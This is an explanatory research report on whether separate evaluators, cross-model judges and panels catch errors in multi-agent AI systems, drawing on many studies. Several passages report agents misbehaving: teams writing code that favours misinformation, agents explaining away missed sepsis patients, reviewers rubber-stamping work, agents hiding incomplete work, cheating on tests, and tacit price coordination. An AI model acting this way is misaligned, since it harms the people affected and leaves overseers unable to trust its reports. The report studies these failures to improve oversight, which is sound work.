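Song's results are weak evidence for withholding even the request. Fresh reviewers given the request scored 4.8 points lower than those without it, just short of statistical significance. They also found fewer of the planted omissions, 13% against 19%, although the request should have helped them there. With three reviewers from other developers, withholding the request changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, and Song didn't test whether those changes were significant. Most of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, could be noticed in the work itself, so a report without such errors would have done well even if it was on the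 wrong subject.

An evaluator that can't see the brief can unfairly reject a report for following a legitimate decision about scope, such as limiting one subagent to Germany and the Netherlands. To prevent this, a developer could have the evaluator first judge the report against the user's request and the evidence, and record its objections. The evaluator would then see the brief and could withdraw objections about scope but not about facts. For example, it could withdraw an objection that France is missing, but not an objection to the claim that sales grew. This procedure is untested, and the evaluator might keep objections that it should drop.

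An evaluator's first reading is best done without earlier scores. In a pilot that Song describes, a verifier and then a director could see the conclusions of earlier stages and merely confirmed them. In the old conversation, the reviewer could also see the first review when writing the second, and the second review's precision was the lowest of the four. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a review, because the reviewer could also see the rest of the history.

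An evaluator with no record of earlier rounds can't tell whether the subagent fixed what it was asked to fix. It may also raise new objections each time, so the work never passes. The developer could give the evaluator a list of the earlier faults, without scores, after it has made its own assessment. The subagent needs the full comments throughout. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* similarly separates the tests an agent runs as it works from a final verdict made in a fresh context.

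To decide whether that verdict is worth paying for, the UT Austin slides suggest multiplying the chance that the reviewer finds something new by the cost of missing it, then comparing the result with the price of the review. If a wrong cargo-bike report would cost the user $500 and a review costs $2, the review saves money when it catches an otherwise missed mistake in more than one in 250 reports. But the slides warn that the chance of finding something new approaches zero when the reviewer gets the same story and does the same work as the first agent.

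## Does a different model judge better?

A new conversation can't give the evaluator knowledge its model lacks, such as the fact that cargo-bike sales fell. Another developer's model might have that knowledge, but it may instead hold the same false belief or be a worse judge in general.

No published experiment appears to have changed only the model that evaluates an orchestrator's subagents, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from models checking answers to questions that people wrote.

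### How much a check adds

The value of a check depends on how often the original answers are right and on two properties of the verifier, the model that accepts or rejects them. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine these into verifier gain, where a is the accuracy of the solver, the model that answers the questions:

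$$\text{gain} = \frac{a \times \text{TPR}}{a \times \text{TPR} + (1-a) \times \text{FPR}} - a$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The top is the share of all answers that are correct and accepted, and the bottom is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 questions right. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 accepts 76 of the 80 correct answers. If its FPR is 0.6, it also accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 86.4% of the 88 accepted answers are correct, a gain of 6.4 percentage points over the solver alone. If its FPR is 0.3, it accepts only six wrong answers, so 92.7% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 12.7 points.

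Accuracy is a poor measure of a verifier's usefulness. A verifier that accepted everything would give the right verdict on 80 of these 100 answers, but its gain would be zero. The gain is positive only if the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is higher than its false positive rate (FPR).

Verifier gain is also meant to predict what happens when a system keeps asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, and the predictions were closer with a limit of ten attempts than with a limit of three. But the prediction assumes that the solver sometimes gets the question right. A subagent with a mistaken brief might explain the growth in cargo-bike sales on every attempt, and each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept the mistake. If the verifier had an FPR of 0.3 and its verdicts were independent, it would accept at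 least one of ten such reports 97% of the time.

### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from seven families on nine benchmarks, which included Sudoku, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Each verifier saw a question and an answer, then reasoned about whether the answer was correct and gave a verdict. In most comparisons, the verifiers were the 21 models with further training to follow instructions or reason. Gains were generally largest when the verifier came from a different family than the model that wrote the answer, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the test.

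Models that solved the problems better were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues think verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

They also suggest that self-checking adds so little because reasoning models may already check their work as they solve a problem, leaving only the mistakes they can't detect. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. These phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, and the families differ in other ways. But if this explanation is right, asking a model to judge itself more strictly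 won't help much, because it still won't detect most of the remaining mistakes.

The comparison with other families may also overstate the advantage of checking their models, because some of those models are weak solvers, which have more room to improve. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, but its score across families is an average over many solvers, both strong and weak. In the earlier example, the verifier with an FPR of 0.3 adds 12.7 points to a solver that is right 80% of the time, but it would add 26 points to one that is right 50% of the time.

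The test could also err in the other direction, by understating the benefit of a truly different model. Its DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, so some pairs counted as unrelated are related.

Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual subjects, because an answer such as a completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, whereas checking a fact usually requires knowing it. The premise about cargo-bike sales is a factual claim, so changing the evaluator's model will help only if the new model knows the figures or can look them up.

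### Tests on newer models

The largest of these open models has 72 billion parameters, and all of them are much less capable than the best models of 2026. In newer tests, the reviewer's ability matters more.

Developers often have one coding agent write a program and another review it. OpenAI offers a plugin that lets Anthropic's Claude Code request a review from OpenAI's Codex (*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, 2026). Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested such pairs on 116 programming problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026). The reviewer saw the problem and the draft and wrote the final version, but couldn't run the code. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

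| Model that wrote the draft | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 as reviewer | GPT-5.5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three programs and broke 13 when it reviewed Claude's drafts, while Claude repaired 26 and broke five when it reviewed GPT-5.5's. Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's work better than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the better programmer, so this isn't clear evidence that a different model judges better. A developer with access to both would have done better to let Claude write the code alone, which cost 23 cents a task and passed 91.4% of the time. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's draft cost 44 cents and passed slightly less often.

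These reviewers rewrote the code, which an evaluator normally doesn't do. An evaluator that could only accept or reject would not have broken the 13 working programs directly, but it might still have rejected them and sent a subagent to repair them unnecessarily.

A similar uncertainty affects *PROVE* (2026), which tests how well models detect wrong answers to questions about medical images. GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen were each worst at checking their own answers. The pooled AUROC was 0.726 when models checked their own answers and 0.821 when they checked another model's. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the others scored 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs. Some of the tests across models used GPT-5.4 as the verifier, so part of the improvement may have come from using a better verifier.

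Song made a more direct comparison, using the same 150 planted errors that tested fresh conversations. Models from other developers looked for the errors in Claude Opus 4.6's work, with the same information as a fresh copy of Claude. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, compared with 28.6% for Claude, a gap that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored 27.0%, so coming from a different developer didn't make up for being a weaker model.

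Adding an outside reviewer helped more than replacing the original reviewer with one. In one run, a review by Claude and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. The error count for Claude's English-language reviews may be too low, which could exaggerate the difference. GPT-5.4's ability also seems to explain much of the gain. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review from each model found 82, which is not a significant difference.

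The best reviewer also varied with the type of work. On code written by Claude, a fresh copy of Claude did better than the outside reviewers, with an F1 of 40.7% against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 given the same information. On tutorials, every outside reviewer did better than Claude. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they are a reason not to choose an evaluator for reports based on its record on code.

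Outside evaluators also make their own mistakes. About 9% of their false alarms seemed to reflect gaps in their knowledge, and in most of these the evaluator dismissed a feature or tool as non-existent. An outside evaluator could similarly reject a cargo-bike report because it mentions a new manufacturer missing from the evaluator's training data.

### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 bad reports. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only four of the same reports, but if they miss the same 20, the second judge adds nothing. Researchers describe this overlap with an error correlation, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. At a correlation of 0.5, both judges miss 12 of the bad reports.

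Copies of one model can make very similar choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), 18 of 30 agents building a game independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was free to build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could talk to one another.

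Anthropic warns that a bad decision by one agent is likely to be repeated by many. Its examples show agents making choices rather than judging other agents' work, and it didn't run the same exercises with groups of different models.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) varied the models across 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored both. With two copies of a small Mistral model, both agents failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between the two agents' failures. Using one from another company brought no consistent further improvement.

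Using a judge from a different company may help less than expected because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

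In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure this similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. The basic calculation is:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{chance overlap}}{1 - \text{chance overlap}}$$

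If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, their similarity is 12/18, or 0.67. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

They also found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A judge from another company can therefore still favour a model that makes similar mistakes.

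Newer models from different companies still tend to make mistakes on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Among the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

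Some of this apparent convergence may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on four questions in 100, three excellent judges will all seem to make the same four mistakes. For judges that are right more than 90% of the time, those four would be a large part of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but that doesn't show whether key errors inflate the correlation among strong ones.

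A low correlation between models' errors isn't always a good sign, because a judge that guessed at random would also make unrelated errors. The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but that alone doesn't show that the small models would be useful judges.

### Panels of judges

A developer who can't find one independent judge may be tempted to use several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

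$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families and a correlation of 0.391, which makes it equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this number above about 2.6.

The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those 319. If the judges had made their errors independently, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

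The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member clearly beat it. But a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel would still have been more accurate, on average, than a judge chosen at random.

A panel can also outperform each of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product information, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt did so even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports little improvement beyond about three judges, so three well-chosen judges may provide most of the benefit of nine at a much lower cost.

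Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of three strong judges with a mixed panel of six leading models and five small open ones. Their results most clearly illustrate the choice between quality and diversity. RewardBench tests several kinds of judgement, including factual accuracy, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

| | RewardBench, three strong judges | RewardBench, mixed panel | PKU-SafeRLHF, three strong judges | PKU-SafeRLHF, mixed panel |
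|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a judge | 92% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Effective votes | 1.41 | 3.83 | 1.37 | 3.11 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 93.3% | 91.5% | 68.0% | 71.3% |

The strong judges beat the mixed panel when they were much more accurate than its average member, and lost when the gap was small. The margins were only seven and ten pairs of answers, so they could be luck, but the pattern makes sense because extra independent votes help only if the voters are nearly as good as the strong judges.

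Models can check answers without reading them. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had several models solve each problem separately, without seeing the proposed answers, and accepted the answer that most of them reached. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers to each. When a model scored the candidates, it chose a correct one 30.0% of the time. The most common candidate was correct 36.7% of the time. The jury's choice was correct 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates.

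This works because there are many ways to be wrong and the models rarely give the same wrong answer, but it fails when they share a misconception. The jurors never all agreed on the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but they did on 3.0% of a set of graduate science questions and 14.3% of a broad knowledge test.

A whole report has no single answer to compare, but a developer could apply the method to the facts the report depends on. Three models could each look up last year's change in cargo-bike sales without seeing the brief or the report. If they all found a fall of about 3%, the evaluator would have good reason to reject a report that explains why sales grew. The models would need to use different sources, because three readings of the same out-of-date market summary provide little more evidence than one.

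Judges should probably also give their verdicts before they discuss them. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one judge on a panel finds the real sales figures, the others could therefore overlook its objection in discussion or defeat it in a simple majority vote. A safer rule would let any judge block acceptance by citing evidence that someone can check.

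### When difference matters more than quality

A weaker outside judge is the better choice only if the stronger inside judge shares enough of the mistakes it has to catch. Suppose the inside judge catches 90% of ordinary faults, such as bad arithmetic, but only 10% of those that come from a false belief it shares with the orchestrator. Suppose also that the outside judge, which comes from another developer, catches 60% of both kinds.

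| Share of bad reports that come from a shared false belief | Inside judge catches | Outside judge catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 25% | 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 30% | 60% |

The outside judge does better when shared beliefs cause more than 37.5% of the bad reports. That share is probably low for code with good tests and could be much higher for market research.

Rejecting a report if either judge objects would catch 80% of the bad reports in the 50% case, provided the judges' misses are otherwise unrelated. But it would also reject more good reports. If the inside judge wrongly rejects 5% of good reports and the outside judge 15%, together they could reject about 19%. A developer could reduce these false alarms by requiring evidence for each objection.

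An outside judge's quality matters most when the work is good. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't credit a correct answer to it. A weak evaluator could therefore penalise the subagent that found the real sales figures.

Catching mistakes in a brief requires an evaluator that runs on a different model from the orchestrator. Strehlow and colleagues mixed models but used the same one for both of these roles. Replacing only the subagent's model means a different model can detect a false premise during the work, but the orchestrator's model still judges whether the subagent's objection is right.

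Developers can measure the shares in the table, rather than guess them, by having each candidate judge score about 100 reports with known faults. Some of these reports should follow a false premise that the orchestrator wrote unprompted. Developers should also include good reports to measure false alarms. A judge with a lower overall score may be worth adding if it catches faults that the best judge misses.

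## What does a separate evaluator fail to fix?

A separate evaluator achieves little if it only repeats what it receives. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* tests for this with the RI-Bench benchmark, in which a senior agent turns material from others into a decision. Eight models played senior roles from three real institutions in 12,392 episodes. The researchers prepared the material in advance, so they could alter it and see whether the decision changed.

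### Reviewers who repeat what they receive

In the court setting, a model read both sides' arguments in a real US Supreme Court case and wrote a ruling. One side's argument contained a planted error, usually about what the lower court had decided, while the case record gave the correct fact. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. The models may have remembered some of the cases, so this doesn't prove that they checked the record. They tended to correct the error silently, and with ordinary instructions only 9% of rulings pointed it out. If an evaluator silently corrected the sales figure in the cargo-bike report, the orchestrator could repeat its mistake in the next brief.

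Models did worse when they had to weigh opinions. In the peer-review setting, an area chair read a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended acceptance or rejection. A program chair read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. For 118 papers, three vague reviews opposed the conference's real decision and one detailed review supported it. The program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

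Some of those decisions would have gone the same way without any reviews. When the researchers gave the models only the paper, the models' decisions differed from the conference's 31% of the time, so the reviews explain only the remaining 17 percentage points. The table shows how often the models' decisions differed from the conference's, first with ordinary instructions and then with a list of the role's duties added.

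| Model | Paper only | Paper and reviews | Paper only, duties stated | Paper and reviews, duties stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 51% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 42% | 66% | 44% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 71% | 24% | 33% |
| All eight models | 31% | 48% | 34% | 28% |

The vague majority had no net effect on Claude Opus 5 but a very large effect on GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made almost no difference, which suggests that the models responded to the reviewers' stated positions.

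The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases, so the second decision-maker changed very little. The program chair may have rubber-stamped the recommendations, or may have reached the same decisions alone from the same papers and reviews. Reversing some of the area chair's recommendations before the program chair saw them would show how much the program chair relied on them.

The program chair's listed duties included deciding independently and overriding a recommendation that "merely tallies votes". With duties stated for both chairs, the share of decisions that followed the vague majority fell from 48% to 28%. But agreement with a well-argued majority that supported the conference's decision also fell, from 99% to 91%. The instructions seem to have made the models more willing to disagree in general, which helps only when the majority is wrong.

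The majority may have been right, since the conference's decision is only a reference point. In a small pilot, two annotators compared the reviews for four papers. They found the dissenter's individual points accurate more often, but one thought the majority side was better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other thought so on three. The experiment is good evidence that reviews can pull a model away from its own reading of a paper, but weaker evidence that this makes its decisions worse.

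In the third setting, a parliamentary committee chair reported on evidence from witnesses, who had qualified their claims with limits such as a small sample. The reports dropped both of a claim's stated limits in 47% of citations, or 33% when the duties were stated. The true rate is uncertain, because three human annotators' estimates ranged from 14% to 85% on a sample of reports. The same omission would matter if a subagent wrote that cargo-bike sales "may have risen in two countries" and the orchestrator told the user that sales had risen.

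### Goals that disappear when agents divide a task

A team of agents can also neglect a goal that a single agent would have respected. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten tasks were to write a consulting proposal in a situation where US regulators had punished real companies. The other two were to write a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

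Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. The recommender had to attract views without spreading misinformation, and the sepsis program had to save money without missing patients. The researchers scored the software by running it. Language-model judges scored the proposals on business value and on adherence to principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

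| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on two kinds of task. On news recommendations, the gap stayed the same because the newer model improved both scores equally. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

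In one consulting task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and scored 1.0 on ethics but 0.1 on business. The team planned to find customers in low-income postcodes and offer them automatic refinancing, and scored 0.35 on ethics and 0.8 on business. Single agents refused more often in general, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

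In the software teams, a separate coding agent already had to approve each piece of work. In one run, a team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher when they seemed more likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. In another run, a reviewer that had written a more balanced algorithm itself still approved a plan to maximise misinformation. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with the rest of the system.

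### Does dividing the work divide responsibility?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different form of review would have helped. On the sepsis task, a project manager divided the programming among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one version the manager reviewed the coders' work, in another each coder had a separate reviewer, and in a third the coders reviewed one another.

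This is one of the few experiments that include both arrangements, since the manager who reviews is an orchestrator that both briefs and evaluates. None of the three forms of review reliably brought the team up to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. The researchers tested whether each arrangement closed that gap, and their results don't settle which of the two does better.

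The program cannot meet both of the task's requirements, which are to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must catch at least 27. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else costs an average of $1,445 per patient, while an average of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for only 14. The agents therefore have to choose how many sepsis cases to miss, and the researchers use a single agent's choice as their standard.

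With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, the team's program caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. The improvement Shen and colleagues saw with Opus 4.5 therefore didn't continue in later models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a different task, so a good result on one task is a poor predictor of results on another.

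Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Sometimes no agent ran the complete program on patient data. In other runs, an agent saw that the program was missing patients but explained the problem away or treated it as someone else's job. Subagents are often right to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that left nobody responsible for the patients. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort as their group grows.

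In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. The team then performed about as safely as a single agent, including in its worst runs. The researchers also compared the team with a single agent given extra safety instructions, which makes it less likely that the team improved only because its prompts mentioned safety.

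The safety lead both judges the work and repairs it, so this remedy partly reverses the separation of duties. That may be an advantage, because an evaluator who can only reject one coder's module may not be able to fix a fault in how the modules fit together. The manager's specification also needs to be right, because the lead can enforce any mistake in it.

A formal result supports giving one agent the final say. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that two agents can avoid sharing responsibility for a decision only if one of them makes it alone. Larger groups can do so only by electing one agent to decide. If an orchestrator and an evaluator can each veto a report but let a bad one through, both are responsible because either could have prevented it.

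A system can accept that overlap in return for a second chance to catch the error. The theorem doesn't show that adding a veto makes an evaluator careless, because it concerns who could have prevented an outcome, while Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether agents tried. Agents with separate duties may also coordinate, as Anthropic found when sellers in a pricing game matched one another's prices without communicating directly.

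### Failures that begin before the check

Earlier research on failed runs also found that many failures arose before the final check. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. In the paper's final version, which covers 1,642 records of agents' work, 44.2% were failures of specification and system design, 32.3% were failures of coordination, and 23.5% were failures of verification. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) gives an early breakdown in which the first two shares were about 42% and 37%.

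A better evaluator might prevent more than 23.5% of failures, because the categories describe what went wrong, and several parts of a system may have had a chance to stop it. For example, a false premise in a brief is a specification failure, but an evaluator with the user's request and the right evidence might still catch it. Cemri and colleagues found that verifiers often made only superficial checks, and that adding a check against the high-level goal improved task success by 15.6%.

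*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts the 79% of failures in the first two categories of the early breakdown with failures caused by the limits of the underlying model. That contrast is too sharp, because a more capable model might write a clearer specification. The frameworks also ran on older models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

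Later studies haven't updated that breakdown. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer and leaves out many planning and tool-use failures. Zhu and colleagues' more recent analysis attributed most failures to the orchestrator but counted bad briefs and bad audits together. Problems often started early in these studies, but the results can't show what share a separate evaluator would catch.

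*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests checking the instructions to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the standard for the finished work. It also argues that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system. In the sepsis task, every module could work as specified while the complete program sent sick patients home.

### Objections that don't improve the work

Even a correct objection can fail to improve the result. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) cites earlier research in which 53% to 94% of revisions were wrong after a reviewer flagged an error. In another system it describes, a separate reviewer's objections were justified more often than those from a group discussion (precision of 0.861 against 0.644). The system with the reviewer still did worse because the reviewer's objections were less likely to change the final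 answer.

In the paper's experiments, the benefit of review depended heavily on the reviewer. The weakest reviewer changed none of 100 final answers but doubled the number of tokens used. A mid-tier reviewer from another model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and damaged no correct answers. A reviewer that never damages correct answers may therefore be careful, or it may just never change anything.

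Newer models don't always make good reviewers. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct and half wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. When a reviewer saw a correct and a wrong version of the same change, it told them apart in only 4% to 19% of cases.

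At best, a reviewer accepted correct code 15 percentage points more often than wrong code. Suppose 80 of 100 submissions are correct, and a reviewer with that 15-point gap accepts 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones. It passes 76 correct and 16 wrong submissions, so 82.6% of the accepted work is correct. That is a verifier gain of only 2.6 points over the 80% that were correct before review. The result applies to the information these reviewers had, and they might have done much better if they could have tested the assumptions behind the code.

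### Tests and source checks

A test gives the worker evidence it can reproduce. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that asking an agent to recheck its own work brought limited gains relative to the extra cost. Independent critics helped more, partly because they could turn an objection into a test that the current work failed. In one example, the agent used such a test to correct a text-matching pattern and then passed the task. The agent working without a critic ran its own tests but still failed.

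This kind of review, including the revisions, added 13% to 25% to the cost on one benchmark and at most 4% on another. Critics that looked at the agent's changes were more useful than critics that looked at the record of how it worked, scoring 21.2 against 13.2 points on net preference. This fits the advice to give an evaluator the work and the evidence but not the author's reasoning.

A test can be wrong, as one was in Vaid's experiments on cheating, so a subagent needs a way to dispute a test as well as a way to pass it.

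For the cargo-bike report, a program could look up each quoted figure in its source and recalculate every percentage. This would catch a claim that sales grew when the cited table shows a fall, but not the use of a table for the wrong country or an error in the source.

### Proof checkers and the right statement

The most exact outside check is in mathematics, where a program called a proof checker confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Deference or careless reviewing could have wasted the agents' time, but nobody had to trust each agent, because the checker would have rejected any false step they let through.

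A separate proof checker still can't determine whether the statement being proved is the right one. OpenAI's proof shows that fluid speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A proof without that force would establish a different theorem, and a checker would accept either proof if its steps were valid. Conventions can also change what a formal statement means. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, dividing by zero gives zero, so a statement may cover a case its author never considered.

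*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates published mathematics into formal statements and proofs. The system completed about 1,000 entries from a large reference work in two person-months. People still review definitions and conditions that the source leaves implicit. The researchers warn that agents left alone may get stuck, or skip work and hide its true status.

The system also uses agents as evaluators. These auditors inspect the notes for human review and can edit statements, which reduces the experts' work. Because auditors can make mistakes, an edited statement must pass the mechanical check again. If it fails, for example because the source contains a misprint, only a person can approve it.

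### Human review

A person can notice that a correct answer addresses the wrong question, but only with enough time and information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late or has no power to stop it. The guide also warns of overreliance, when people accept incorrect AI output. In studies it discusses, people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Most of that evidence predates agents that could work on long tasks, so it may not predict how people will review days of agents' work.

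Adding agents to a system also doesn't add human reviewers. Suppose ten of 100 reports are bad, and a person has time to check 20 and recognises every bad report they read. If the 20 are chosen at random, the person will catch two bad reports on average. If automatic source checks pick out 20 doubtful reports that include eight of the bad ones, the person will catch eight. Agents could help make this selection, but a bias they share with the orchestrator could lead them to leave out the reports that most need human review.

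People may be able to check the briefs in less time than the reports. If reading a report and its sources takes 30 minutes, 100 reports take 50 hours. If the orchestrator lists the factual assumptions in each brief and a person needs two minutes to check them, 100 briefs take less than three and a half hours. The person could strike out an assumption such as "sales rose again last year" before any subagent had to decide whether to correct it. The list will omit any assumptions the orchestrator fails to identify, so the person should also see the user's original request.
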